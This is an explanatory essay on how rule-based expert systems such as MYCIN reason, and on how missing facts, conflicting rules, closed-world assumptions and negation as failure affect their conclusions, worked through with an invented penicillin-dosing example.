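# Ambiguity and incompleteness in logic-based knowledge systems

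## How a logic-based system reasons, and what can be missing or unclear

A logic-based knowledge system is a computer program that draws conclusions from facts and rules that people have written in a formal notation. Its two main parts are a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies the rules to the facts. The engine itself contains no knowledge of subjects such as medicine or law. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes how researchers at Stanford University took the engine of MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics, and ran it on other sets of rules from medicine and engineering. Keeping the knowledge separate from the engine makes the knowledge easy to inspect and change. However, the engine has no other knowledge to draw on when the knowledge base is missing information or two of its rules support conflicting conclusions.

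Programs of this kind grew out of production systems, sets of if-then rules for rewriting symbols, which the logician Emil Post proposed in 1943. Davis and King trace this history in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*. In the mid-1960s Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL, a program for working out the structure of organic molecules. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, MYCIN drew directly on lessons from DENDRAL. MYCIN is the best documented of the 1970s expert systems (programs meant to perform like a specialist in a narrow field), and Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) collected the papers on it in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978, when its builders retired its store of infectious-disease knowledge without ever having tried it on hospital wards. In industry, XCON, which configured computers for the manufacturer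 DEC, had nearly 10,000 rules, according to Brachman and Levesque (2005). Davis and Shrobe, in *Representations for KBS*, report that a rule system at American Express handled 50 to 75% of credit requests automatically. Businesses still use rule engines for such decisions. Engineers who verify hardware and software use solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical formulas can all be true, and some recent systems have a language model write the formulas.

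### Facts, rules and chaining

A fact in such a system has a small, fixed structure. MYCIN stored each fact as an attribute, an object and a value (the shape of organism 1 is a rod), together with a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 for how strongly the evidence supported or contradicted it. A rule has a premise of one or more conditions and a conclusion to draw when they all hold. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives the rule that if an organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows in air, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. If the three conditions held with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, MYCIN took the lowest, 0.6, as its certainty in the premise and multiplied it by the rule's 0.8 to get 0.48 for the conclusion.

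Apart from the numbers, each use of a rule is an instance of modus ponens, the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". The engine can chain these steps in two directions.

Forward chaining starts from the facts. Davis and King describe the engine as a loop that selects a rule matching the current facts, executes it, and begins again with whatever the rule has added. In Davis and Shrobe's family example, Abe is a parent of Ike, Ike is a parent of Jake, and Abe is male. One rule makes a parent's parent a grandparent, so the engine adds the fact that Abe is Jake's grandparent. With that fact added, the rule that makes every male grandparent a grandfather now matches.

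Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether Abe is Jake's grandfather. The engine looks for a rule whose conclusion would answer it and turns that rule's conditions into new questions, repeating this until it reaches stored facts. If Abe has a second son, Ishmael, the engine may try him first, find no child of his called Jake, then go back and try Ike. MYCIN worked mainly in this direction. Every consultation began with one goal rule, about whether the patient had an organism that required therapy, and the program reasoned back from there, asking the physician when it needed a value. It asked for laboratory results straight away, but for matters of judgement, such as whether an organism was a contaminant, it first tried to derive the answer from its rules.

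Entailment is the standard for judging what the chaining procedure produces. A knowledge base entails a statement if the statement is true in every situation in which the knowledge base is true. Logicians call an engine sound if it derives only statements that the knowledge base entails, and complete if it derives all of them. A sound engine can still derive false conclusions if it starts from a false fact, which is why Davis and Shrobe warn that an inference system that preserves truth does not guarantee correct answers.

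### A patient with an empty field

The following example is invented and is not medical advice. A small knowledge base has three rules:

- R1: IF the infection is bacterial AND the patient has no penicillin allergy THEN give penicillin.
- R2: IF the infection is severe THEN give the full dose.
- R3: IF the kidneys are impaired THEN give half the dose.

The patient has a severe bacterial infection and impaired kidneys. The allergy field in the record is empty.

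When we run the engine forward by hand, it first tests R1, whose first condition matches a stored fact. The second condition depends on whether the patient has a penicillin allergy, which is not recorded either way, so R1 does not fire. (An engine that works under the closed-world assumption treats every basic statement it cannot derive as false, so it would conclude that the patient has no allergy and recommend penicillin.) The engine then tests R2, which prescribes the full dose for a severe infection, and R3, which prescribes half the dose for impaired kidneys. The patient has both conditions, so both rules match at the same time, and neither has priority. The run has to stop here because the example does not include a way to choose between them. Engineers leave this kind of choice to a procedure called conflict resolution.

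If the engine instead runs backward from the question "should this patient get penicillin?", it reaches the empty field immediately and never checks the dose rules. The overlap between R2 and R3 appears only when somebody asks about the dose, so a user can work with a faulty rule base for a long time without encountering the fault.

Two patients could both fit the record, one allergic to penicillin and the other not. R1 requires penicillin only for the patient without the allergy. All three rules still hold if nobody gives the drug to the allergic patient. Since the knowledge base is true in both situations, it entails neither "give penicillin" nor "do not give penicillin".

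The knowledge base entails too much about the doses. "Full dose" and "half the dose" both follow, and they are logically consistent because no rule excludes giving both. Morell (1989), in *Use of Metaknowledge in the Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*, gives the example of a database of football players in which Joe is male and Joe is pregnant. One cannot detect the contradiction without knowing what the symbols stand for. Suppose somebody repairs the penicillin example by adding a rule that no patient gets two different doses. The facts and rules then cannot all be true together, and in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement. Davis and Shrobe include that inference among their derived rules under the label GIGO, short for "garbage in, garbage out".

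### What can be missing

The empty allergy field is a missing fact. This is the easiest kind of gap to notice because the system has a place for the answer, and the rule that uses the answer shows what to ask.

If the physician fills in the field with yes, R1 fails outright, and the example has no rule for an allergic patient. The engine recommends no drug, and asking the physician more questions will not help because the engine already has every fact its rules could use. This is a missing rule, which Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe define in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* as a situation that requires a particular inference but in which no rule succeeds and produces the desired conclusion.

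An existing rule can also lack a condition it needs. R2 prescribes the full dose for anyone with a severe infection, but whoever wrote it presumably had patients with working kidneys in mind. If R2 had included "AND the kidneys are not impaired", it would not have fired for this patient or overlapped with R3. The conflict between the two doses is therefore also a case of incompleteness. A missing condition is more dangerous than a missing rule, because the rule fires too often and nothing marks its answer as doubtful. TEIRESIAS, a companion program to MYCIN, looked for such omissions. It kept a model of the conditions that existing rules used to reach a given type of conclusion, and when an expert entered a new rule without one of them, it proposed the missing clause, as Suwa and colleagues describe. This method depends on the older rules being right, so it can't propose the kidney condition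 if they all omit it.

Sometimes the system's vocabulary lacks a term for a relevant fact. Suppose the patient takes another medicine that interacts badly with penicillin. The three rules have no term for other medicines, so the physician cannot enter this fact, and nobody can write a rule about it until somebody extends the vocabulary. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, examined MYCIN for such gaps. Its concepts included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It represented patients only partially, since it gathered facts about one patient and could not compare two. The Stanford group finished MYCIN before scientists understood Legionnaires' disease, and a physician who typed in a new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". That reply at least exposed the gap, but MYCIN's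 advice on cholera recommended only an antibiotic and gave no sign that anything was missing.

Some of these limits come from the form of the rules. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy writes that MYCIN could not predict what would happen if a doctor gave the patient penicillin. Its rules led from findings to a recommended treatment but did not describe what a treatment does to a patient, although the physicians who supplied the rules had certainly thought about it. Davis and Shrobe add that a rule language like MYCIN's cannot express that one patient caught an infection two days before another, because each rule refers to the attributes of a single object. MYCIN's vocabulary included 65 clinical parameters in 1975, and Shortliffe called it "a dubious assumption at present" that they covered everything of clinical relevance.

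### What can be unclear

A system can have plenty of knowledge and still be unable to reach a conclusion because that knowledge is ambiguous. Here, ambiguity means that several facts, rules or readings fit a case and nothing in the system determines which to use.

R2 and R3 are the plainest example of several rules applying at once, which is not a fault in itself. If both had concluded "full dose", the engine would have reached the same result twice. In a system that adds up evidence, as MYCIN did, even this is a problem, because the same evidence counts double. Suwa and colleagues use "conflict" only for two rules that succeed in the same situation with conflicting results. Morell thinks a knowledge base should hold information about its own contents, including how to choose between two pieces of knowledge when both apply. The penicillin example has no such information.

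It can also be unclear which facts a rule should use. The patient's forty-page chart might contain a normal kidney test from last year, a poor one from this morning, and a note about a childhood rash after an unnamed antibiotic. The system then needs a way to decide which test determines whether R3 applies and whether the rash belongs in the allergy field. MYCIN partly addressed this sort of problem. Shortliffe describes selecting the parameters that matter for a given patient as one of the program's tasks. Backward chaining did much of this selection, because the program pursued only the values required by a rule it was examining. The program also kept a tree that linked each organism to the culture it came from, so that in a patient with three cultures, a rule about "the site of the culture" referred to the right one. Both methods rely on connections that somebody foresaw, so neither would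 link a childhood rash to a penicillin allergy unless a rule already did.

Then there is the wording. "Half the dose" in R3 could mean half the standard dose, or half of whatever dose the other rules have set. On the latter reading R2 and R3 do not conflict at all: R2 sets the full dose and R3 halves it. The author of the rule knew which was meant, and the English does not show it. Logicians have a stock example in "everybody loves somebody", which can mean that each person has someone to love, or that there is one person whom everybody loves. In formal notation the two readings differ only in the order of the quantifiers, the symbols for "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃):

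∀x ∃y Loves(x, y)

∃y ∀x Loves(x, y)

The lower formula implies the upper one, but the upper does not imply the lower. Davis and Shrobe prove the valid direction in nine lines, then give a bogus proof of the other and ask their students to find the faulty step. An engine that receives the wrong formula will still reason from it correctly. The formula no longer shows the ambiguity, because whoever did the formalisation, the translation of ordinary language into logical formulas, has already picked a reading, perhaps without noticing that there were two.

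Users need to be able to tell a gap from an ambiguity, because filling a gap takes more knowledge, while resolving an ambiguity means choosing among things the system already has. MYCIN's certainty factors did not distinguish between them. A value of 0 meant either that there was no evidence about a hypothesis or that the evidence for and against it balanced out. A physician who saw only the number could not tell whether to order a test or weigh two results already on file.

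### Three senses of "incomplete"

In the practical sense, a knowledge base is incomplete if it lacks a fact, rule, condition or concept needed to settle a question in its field. Logicians use a stricter standard, by which a knowledge base is complete only if, for every statement in its language, it entails either the statement or its negation. A knowledge base whose single entry is "the infection is bacterial or viral" is incomplete by this standard, since it entails neither "the infection is bacterial" nor "the infection is not bacterial". So is nearly every useful knowledge base, but mostly on questions that nobody will ask, which is why the practical definition is limited to questions in the field.

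When a proof procedure is incomplete, the engine cannot find some answers that the knowledge base entails. Two more invented rules, added to the example, illustrate this: IF the patient has a penicillin allergy THEN take a blood culture, and IF the patient has no penicillin allergy THEN take a blood culture. The patient either has the allergy or does not, so the blood culture follows whatever value belongs in the empty field. An engine restricted to modus ponens cannot reach this conclusion, because neither rule can fire until its condition is an established fact. A theorem prover would reach it by reasoning by cases. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that rule-based systems are deductively less powerful than theorem provers, partly because modus ponens is their only rule of inference. Morell lists inadequate deductive power as a source of incompleteness, alongside inadequate expressiveness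 and an inadequate knowledge base, but thought it unlikely in a standard system. That looks too optimistic for systems like MYCIN. It is fair for rules with only positive conditions, where modus ponens reaches every basic fact that follows, but R1 already has a negative condition.

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems are a separate matter, and their name makes them easy to confuse with his completeness theorem, which is about proof procedures. He proved that in first-order logic, the standard logic of "every", "some", "and", "or" and "not", every statement that the axioms entail has a proof. A program that generates all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find a proof if one exists. If none exists, the search may never end, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide in every case whether a proof exists.

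The incompleteness theorems apply to axioms that include enough arithmetic. If such axioms are consistent and a program can list them, some statement in their language can be neither proved nor refuted from them. The proof constructs such a statement, which Davis and Shrobe summarize as "I have no proof". Adding that statement as an axiom produces a larger set with another undecidable statement. An empty allergy field is a different kind of gap. Somebody can fill it by asking the patient, and the theorems don't apply to the rules about penicillin because those rules contain no arithmetic.

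## When a missing fact stops an inference

While the allergy field is empty, R1 cannot fire, and neither can any rule that needs R1's conclusion. Suppose the knowledge base also has two more invented rules:

- R4: IF the patient gets penicillin THEN prescribe a ten-day course.
- R5: IF the patient is on a ten-day course THEN book a check-up for day ten.

If the physician enters "no allergy", the engine goes from R1 to R4 to R5 and books the check-up. If the field stays empty, the engine reaches none of those three rules' conclusions. R2 and R3 still fire because neither mentions allergies, so the engine derives two doses for a drug it has not recommended. A clerk who notices the missing check-up has no particular reason to suspect an allergy field three rules back.

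### Yes, no and unknown

Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, treat a query as a question about what the knowledge base implies. The answer to a query q is yes if the knowledge base entails q, no if it entails "not q", and unknown if it entails neither. For example, suppose a patient's record entails that the infection is bacterial but doesn't show whether the patient is allergic to penicillin. The answer to "Is the infection bacterial?" is yes, but the answer to "Should this patient get penicillin?" is unknown.

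The answer is still unknown if the physician enters "allergic". R1 gives a condition for prescribing penicillin, but no rule forbids the drug in other cases, so "do not give penicillin" does not follow. Someone would have to add a rule against giving penicillin to allergic patients for the system to answer no.

Many inference engines answer queries only with "yes" or "no". In David Poole and Alan Mackworth's online textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* (artint.info), the answer is "yes" if the query follows from the knowledge base and "no" if it does not. A "no" can mean either that the knowledge base refutes the statement or that it leaves the statement open, so users can't assume the statement is false.

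The same problem arises when a query asks for a list. Suppose a table records that Ann has no penicillin allergy and Ben has one, while Carla's field is empty, and somebody asks which patients have no allergy. Database theorists look at every complete table that the incomplete one could stand for, which they call its completions. Here there are two. If Carla has the allergy, the answer is Ann. If she does not, the answer is Ann and Carla. The certain answers are the ones that appear in the result for every completion, so Ann is the only one. For a query Q and an incomplete database D, the definition is

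cert(Q, D) = ⋂ { Q(D′) : D′ is a completion of D }

where Q(D′) is the set of answers that Q gets from the completion D′, and the symbol ⋂ keeps only the answers common to all those sets. Carla is a possible answer but not a certain one.

The certain answers are the right list for a nurse about to hand out penicillin. They are less useful to someone deciding whom to ask about allergies, since Carla is missing from them. They can also lose information. If the question is how many patients have no allergy, one completion gives 1 and the other gives 2, so no number is certain, even though we know it is 1 or 2.

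### What MYCIN did with "unknown"

In MYCIN, two procedures called MONITOR and FINDOUT dealt with missing values. As Shortliffe describes them, MONITOR went through a rule's conditions in order and called FINDOUT whenever a condition needed a value the program did not have. For a laboratory result, FINDOUT asked the physician first and tried to infer the value from other rules if the reply was UNKNOWN. For a matter of judgement, it tried the rules before asking, so it had nothing else to try after an UNKNOWN. FINDOUT looked for each value only once per patient, culture or organism. Similarly, if a user replies "unknown" to AILog, a logic programming system described in artint.info's *Ask-the-user*, the system can still use any rules that bear on the statement it asked about.

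MYCIN's designers expected UNKNOWN to be a common reply. *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, by van Melle, reproduces a sample consultation in which the physician does not know the identity of an organism from a blood culture. The program then asks about the organism's stain, its shape and where it probably entered the body. After about 50 questions, it lists four possible identities and recommends gentamicin, which covers all of them.

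The inferred value could be quite weak. In another of van Melle's examples, MYCIN reports that it has already established that the identity of an organism is known. When the physician asks how, MYCIN replies that the physician wasn't sure of the identity when asked, so it used a rule that pointed to a group A streptococcus with a certainty of 0.29. MYCIN treated a value as known once the certainty of its best-supported hypothesis exceeded 0.2, a threshold that Shortliffe says the group chose empirically. The identity therefore counted as known at 0.29, although the program did show the number to a physician who asked.

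When neither the rules nor the physician could supply a value, MYCIN skipped the rule that needed it, so an undecided condition had nearly the same effect as a false one. The exception was a few early rules with an "otherwise" part, which applied only when the premise was known to be false. The rule that started every consultation had such a part, under which the program told the physician that the patient did not need therapy if no organism required treatment. An undecided premise produced no conclusion, which is clearly safer here. The developers later removed the "otherwise" parts because rules seldom used them.

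Negative conditions need more care because "no penicillin allergy" can mean either that there is evidence against an allergy or only that there is no good evidence for one. MYCIN had a separate test for each meaning. The table applies Shortliffe's definitions of these tests to the hypothesis that the patient is allergic to penicillin. An empty field has a certainty of 0.

| Test | Succeeds if the certainty of an allergy is | Result for an empty field |
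|---|---|---|
| SAME | above 0.2 | fails |
| NOTSAME | 0.2 or lower | succeeds |
| THOUGHTNOT | below −0.2 | fails |

If a programmer had entered R1 with THOUGHTNOT, the empty field would have blocked the rule. With NOTSAME, R1 would have fired and recommended penicillin. This amounts to negation as failure (concluding "not p" because the attempt to prove p has failed) inside a single condition. A physician who dictates "and the patient has no penicillin allergy" has not specified which test the programmer should use.

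MYCIN considered drug allergies after it had picked drugs for the likely organisms, rather than in a rule like R1. At that stage it ran rules that could exclude a drug, such as one that ruled out tetracycline for young children, whose bones and teeth are still developing. If the program ignores a rule that recommends a drug, it won't prescribe the drug because of that rule, but if it ignores a rule that excludes a drug, the drug stays on the list. On Shortliffe's description, a physician who answered UNKNOWN to a question about an allergy would therefore have left the drug in place unless another rule removed it.

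The program also kept the physician's answers in a table so that it could rerun the consultation. Shortliffe had in mind a physician who answers several questions with UNKNOWN, returns a day or so later with the laboratory results, and has to answer only the questions that the new results affect.

### Reasoning by cases

In van Melle's consultation MYCIN never found out which of four organisms it was dealing with, but the same drug was suitable for all of them. The simplest version of this situation has a knowledge base with three statements:

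- A or B.
- If A then X.
- If B then X.

"A or B" is true when only A holds, only B holds, or both hold. In each case, at least one of the rules gives X, so the knowledge base entails X.

Suppose a knowledge base states that A or B holds and has rules that derive X from either one. An engine restricted to modus ponens cannot derive X, because neither A nor B is an established fact. For the same reason, it cannot conclude that a patient needs a blood culture when that follows whether or not the patient is allergic, but the allergy status is unknown. An engine that reasons by cases can derive X. It assumes A and derives X, then drops that assumption, assumes B and derives X again. Since A or B must hold, it can conclude X without knowing which. To do this, the engine must keep what it derives under each assumption separate, and a simple rule engine has no way to do so.

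Writing the rules differently doesn't help. In MYCIN, an author who wanted "if A or B or C then D" had to enter three rules, one for each condition. Together they are logically equivalent to the single rule, but each still applies only if its own condition is satisfied.

MYCIN could not store "A or B" as a fact. It stored A and B as rival hypotheses, each with its own certainty. Suppose A and B each have a certainty of 0.5, and two fully certain rules infer X, one from A and the other from B. Each rule then gives X a certainty of 0.5, and Shortliffe's formula for combining two positive certainties, x + y(1 − x), yields 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. But if A and B are the only possibilities, X is logically certain. With five rival hypotheses at 0.2 each, none exceeds the threshold of 0.2, so none of the five rules fires, even if all five lead to X.

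Yet the program recommended one drug for four possible organisms. In the version Shortliffe describes, a separate procedure, written as ordinary program code rather than as rules, chose drugs by looking for ones that covered several of the possible organisms at once. This had much the same effect as reasoning by cases, but only for choosing drugs, so I would not call it a general method of reasoning by cases.

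### What incomplete knowledge costs

Levesque and Brachman argue that more sophisticated engines face this difficulty too. They say the main use of first-order logic in a knowledge base is to record partial knowledge, for example that Bill or George is a parent of Sue, or that Bill has a male cousin whose name we don't know. The expressive power of the language determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". The engine may later have to consider every possibility that was left open.

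Levesque and Brachman illustrate this with a database. A small table of university courses lists two in computer science, csc248 and csc373. If the table is complete and every name stands for a different course, a program can answer "how many computer science courses are there?" by counting rows. Suppose we also know that csc148 or csc149 or both are computer science courses, and that csc373 is the only computer science course with an odd number. Since csc149 has an odd number, it cannot be a computer science course, so csc148 must be one and the answer is three. Counting rows would not give this answer, and an ordinary table could not record the "or". They point out that maps have the same limitation, because a mapmaker cannot show that a river passes through one of two distant towns without choosing which one.

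Each empty yes-or-no field doubles the number of possible completions of a record, so ten empty fields give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 completions and thirty give more than a billion. A good theorem prover does not check them one by one. But deciding whether a formula follows from a knowledge base is co-NP-complete even in a language without "every" and "some", and computer scientists strongly doubt that any algorithm solves co-NP-complete problems quickly in every case. Church and Turing showed that once the language includes these words, no algorithm can decide every case.

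Levesque and Brachman describe a trade-off in which reasoning correctly in a language becomes harder as the language becomes more expressive. They compare two languages for describing classes of things, such as people whose every friend is a doctor. The task is to decide whether one description covers everything that another covers. In the smaller language, this takes time proportional to the square of the length of the descriptions. The larger language adds only one operator, which can narrow "friend" to "male friend", but the task becomes as hard as deciding whether one formula built from "and", "or" and "not" implies another. Neither language contains "or" or "not", but Levesque and Brachman show how to translate formulas that do contain them into descriptions in the larger language.

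All this concerns the worst case, and Levesque and Brachman accept that a theorem prover may behave well on a wide range of questions. They worry about a robot that has to know whether it is raining before it can act, and that gets stuck on a logically difficult question about its umbrella. They write that nobody seems able to characterise an average case, so nobody can promise that the robot will get its answer in time. Engineers use solvers to check hardware designs, which suggests that many practical formulas are far from the worst case, but this does not provide the guarantee that Levesque and Brachman wanted.

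One remedy is to stop the prover after a fixed time and have it answer "unknown". Levesque and Brachman consider this better than a wrong answer or no answer, but they call it a pseudo-solution because the answer then depends on the speed and search strategy of a particular program. The user also cannot tell whether the knowledge base leaves the question open or the program ran out of time, and a new fact would be needed only in the first case.

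### Tracing a missing answer

Sometimes an engine cannot prove a statement g that somebody knows to be true in the world. Poole and Mackworth's *Knowledge-Level Debugging*, on artint.info, gives a procedure for finding which piece of knowledge is missing.

1. Look for a rule that concludes g and whose conditions are all true in the world.
2. If there is one, the engine must have failed to prove at least one of its conditions. Take that condition as the new g and return to step 1.
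3. If there is no such rule, stop and report g. The knowledge base lacks a fact or rule for it.

Their example is the wiring of a house, where a lamp is lit but the engine cannot prove it. One rule concludes that the lamp is lit if it is a light, works and has power. All three conditions are true, but the engine can prove only the first two. The lamp has power if a certain wire is live, and there are two rules for that wire: it is live if switch s2 is up and one feeding wire is live, or if s2 is down and another feeding wire is live. The person debugging sees that the switch is down, so the second rule is relevant. The engine can prove that the second feeding wire is live, but it has no fact or rule from which to conclude that s2 is down, so the procedure reports that statement.

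When an inference stops because a switch position is missing, artint.info's *Querying the User* suggests leaving switch positions out of the model and marking them as facts that the engine may ask the user about. The designer of the wiring model could not be expected to know them, and adding the current position to the model may not be the best fix, since somebody will flip the switch again.

The same procedure works on the penicillin example. Suppose the patient has no allergy and should get penicillin. Both conditions of R1 are true, and the engine can prove that the infection is bacterial, so the search ends at the missing fact, "no penicillin allergy". Now suppose the patient is allergic and should get another antibiotic. No rule concludes that the patient should get another antibiotic, so the procedure stops immediately and reports that this statement lacks a rule.

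The procedure depends on a person who knows what is true. In the wiring example anyone can look at the switch, but in medicine the physician may be consulting the program because the truth is in doubt. The procedure also assumes rules with plain positive conditions, so in R1 we have to treat "no penicillin allergy" as a basic statement. It can also mislead when the knowledge base contains "A or B" and the rules "if A then X" and "if B then X". Suppose A is true. The engine fails to prove X, the search moves on to A, and the procedure reports a missing fact or rule for A. But X already followed from the knowledge base, so the better fix is to improve the engine's reasoning rather than add a fact.

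### Abduction

Sometimes nobody knows which premise is true, and a program can only look for premises that would make the proof work. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this kind of reasoning abduction. Deduction goes from premises to what follows from them, while abduction goes from an observation to premises that would explain it. In the definition from artint.info's *Abduction*, we have a knowledge base KB and a list of statements that the program may assume. An explanation of g is a set H of these statements such that

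KB ∪ H ⊨ g, and KB ∪ H is consistent,

where KB ∪ H is the knowledge base with the assumptions added and ⊨ means "entails". The consistency requirement is there because a contradiction would entail g along with everything else. An explanation is minimal if no smaller part of it would already explain g.

The textbook illustrates this with a few deliberately crude medical rules. Influenza and smoking each cause bronchitis, and bronchitis causes wheezing. If a patient wheezes, there are two minimal explanations, {influenza} and {smokes}. Either would complete the proof, and the knowledge base contains nothing that favors one over the other. The system started with a gap, because it could not derive the wheezing, and the search for an explanation turned that gap into an ambiguity.

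More observations do not always reduce the number of explanations. If the patient also has a fever, there are still two, {influenza} and {smokes, infection}. If we instead learn that the wheezing patient is a non-smoker, smoking becomes inconsistent and only influenza can explain the wheezing. A useful question is therefore one on which the remaining explanations differ. A larger model can have many more explanations. Poole, Mackworth and Goebel (1998), in *Computational Intelligence*, list six for one light being dark while another is lit. Some involve a broken bulb or switch, and others just a switch in the wrong position.

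Abduction can do harm when people forget that its results are guesses. A program asked for a premise that would complete the proof of "give penicillin" will offer "the patient has no penicillin allergy". This premise is consistent with the record only because the allergy field is empty, and the program has no evidence for it except that it would complete the proof. Premises supplied by a language model need the same caution, because a solver that accepts the proof has checked only that the conclusion follows from the premises.

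One way to choose among explanations is to prefer the most probable one. Boutilier and Becher (1995) give the example of wet grass, for which a sprinkler is a much more probable explanation than a tanker truck that exploded in front of the yard. Somebody has to add information about how likely things are to the rules, and the method ignores how much harm a wrong guess would do. Most people are not allergic to penicillin, so the more probable value for an empty allergy field is "no allergy". If a system routinely filled in that value, R1 would recommend penicillin to every allergic patient with a bacterial infection and a blank field.

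## When a missing fact is treated as false

Many systems would put "no allergy" in the blank field without estimating how common the allergy is. Their general policy is to count as false anything the knowledge base does not entail. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called this policy the closed-world assumption and defined it logically. In one of his examples, a user of an airline database finds no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, and concludes that it does not. Under the opposite policy, the open-world assumption, the answer would be "unknown".

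### What the assumption adds

The definition concerns basic statements, which apply a single property or relation to named things, such as "Ann is allergic to penicillin". For every basic statement that the knowledge base does not entail, the closed-world assumption adds the negation:

CWA(KB) = KB ∪ { ¬a : a is a basic statement and KB ⊭ a }

Here ¬ means "not" and ⊭ means "does not entail".

Reiter illustrates the effect with four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C. His table has four entries: a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If somebody asks who does not teach B, the answer under the open-world assumption is an empty list, because the table does not rule out c or d teaching B. A better answer would require entering the eight negative facts too, such as "d does not teach B". The closed-world assumption supplies all eight, and the answer becomes c and d.

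In a real database, negative facts outnumber positive ones by far more than two to one. An airline would have to record that it has no direct flight from Toronto to Bombay, none from Moscow to Bombay, and so on for nearly every pair of cities in the world. Reiter remarks in *On Reasoning by Default* that most of what we know about any world is negative.

Queries also take less computation. To list everyone who is a doctor or a nurse, an engine can look up the doctors, look up the nurses and merge the lists. Reiter proved that this always works under the closed-world assumption. It can fail under the open-world assumption, because a knowledge base may entail that Kim is a doctor or a nurse without entailing either one, in which case Kim appears on neither list.

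The drawback is that the closed knowledge base can never answer "unknown" to a basic question, because for every basic statement it entails either the statement or its negation. Reiter says explicitly that this presumes total knowledge of the domain. If the people who run the database don't know whether a teaches C, they cannot leave the entry out, because the database would treat its absence as a "no".

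### Negation as failure and Clark's completion

To apply the definition, an engine needs a way to find out that a statement is not entailed. The usual method is negation as failure, in which the engine concludes "not p" when its search for a proof of p fails. The programming languages Planner and Prolog used this method in the 1970s, before anyone had explained what it meant in logic. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) explained it by showing that every negative conclusion the engine draws this way follows from a "completed" version of the knowledge base.

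Completion turns rules into definitions. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, gives the version for simple statements. Suppose the rules for a are

a ← b₁, …, a ← bₙ

where the arrow means "if" and each b stands for all the conditions of one rule. The completion replaces them with

a ↔ b₁ ∨ … ∨ bₙ

so a is true if and only if the conditions of at least one rule hold. If no rule or fact has a as its conclusion, the completion is a ↔ false.

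The blank allergy field now has a definite effect. We can write R1, the penicillin rule, as

penicillin ← bacterial ∧ ∼allergy

where ∼ stands for negation as failure. The engine finds "bacterial" among the stored facts. For ∼allergy it starts a separate search for a proof that the patient is allergic. No fact or rule provides one, so the search fails, ∼allergy succeeds, and the engine recommends penicillin. R4 and R5 then fire as well, and the patient has a ten-day course and a check-up on day ten. The same result follows from the completion, in which "bacterial" is true, "allergy" is false, and "penicillin" is equivalent to "bacterial and not allergy".

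Completion also changes the answer for a patient with a recorded allergy. R1 alone leaves open whether such a patient should get penicillin, but once R1 is treated as the full definition of who gets it, "do not give penicillin" follows. That answer is right here, but it depends on the assumption that R1 covers every case in which penicillin should be given. If the knowledge base's only rule for detecting allergies were based on a rash after an earlier dose, the completion of that rule would wrongly imply that no patient without such a rash is allergic.

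*Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule* (Jaffar et al., 1983) proves that the method also finds every negated basic fact that follows from the completion, provided the rules have only positive conditions. But the completion and the closed-world assumption do not always agree. With the single rule "p if p", the closed-world assumption adds "not p", because the rule does not entail p. The completion is p ↔ p, which holds whether p is true or false, so it does not entail "not p". An engine that searches for a proof of p loops forever and never reports a failure.

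The result also depends on how well the engine finds proofs. An engine restricted to modus ponens cannot derive X from "A or B", "if A then X" and "if B then X". If it also used negation as failure, it would conclude "not X", even though the knowledge base entails X. A time limit can cause the same error if the program counts an unfinished search as a failed one. Reiter points out that better search methods cannot remove the problem in general, because no algorithm can always establish that a statement has no proof.

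### Taking a conclusion back

Suppose the physician learns of the allergy an hour later and enters it. The search for a proof of "allergy" now succeeds, so ∼allergy fails and R1 no longer fires. The new fact has removed three conclusions (the recommendation, the ten-day course and the check-up), even though the knowledge base still contains every earlier fact.

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that whatever follows from a set of statements still follows when more statements are added. A logic is non-monotonic if additional knowledge can invalidate a conclusion. *Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives an example about holiday resorts. From the fact that a resort is on the beach, the system infers that guests can swim there. Adding that the resort is on an enclosed bay near a big city removes that conclusion. Adding that the city is in British Columbia, which has a rule of its own, restores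 it.

People revise their views in much the same way, so non-monotonicity is not a fault in itself, but it means the engine must find every conclusion that rested on the old assumption. Reiter describes a travel program that plans a whole trip on the assumption that its client will start from Palo Alto. If the client turns out to be starting from Los Angeles, the program should change the first leg, and perhaps the last, and leave the rest alone. To do this, it has to store the assumptions behind each conclusion. In the penicillin example, an engine that only adds facts would leave the check-up in the diary. Even with perfect records, an engine cannot undo actions already taken on a withdrawn conclusion, such as a dose that a nurse has given.

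### Where the assumption breaks down

A single "or" statement can make the closed-world assumption produce a contradiction. Suppose the knowledge base contains only "A or B". It entails neither A nor B, so the assumption adds both "not A" and "not B", and the three statements cannot all be true. For example, if a physician records only that an infection is bacterial or viral, the assumption adds that it is not bacterial and not viral, which contradicts the record.

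Reiter showed that closing the world never produces a contradiction if the knowledge base is consistent and every rule has only positive conditions and at most one conclusion. Logicians call such rules Horn clauses. R1 is not a Horn clause because it has a negative condition. Once the infection is known to be bacterial, R1, as an ordinary logical formula, amounts to "the patient has a penicillin allergy or should get penicillin", which has the form "A or B". Reiter's assumption would then add both "no allergy" and "no penicillin", which together contradict R1. Clark's completion avoids this contradiction because it uses R1 only to define who gets penicillin, never as evidence about allergies.

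Jack Minker proposed a more cautious assumption in 1982. It adds "not a" only if a is false in every minimal situation, meaning one in which no true basic statement could become false without violating the knowledge base. For "A or B", the minimal situations are A alone and B alone, so it adds neither negation. Applied to R1 as a logical formula, it avoids the contradiction but leaves both the allergy and the penicillin open, so the physician's answer is again "unknown".

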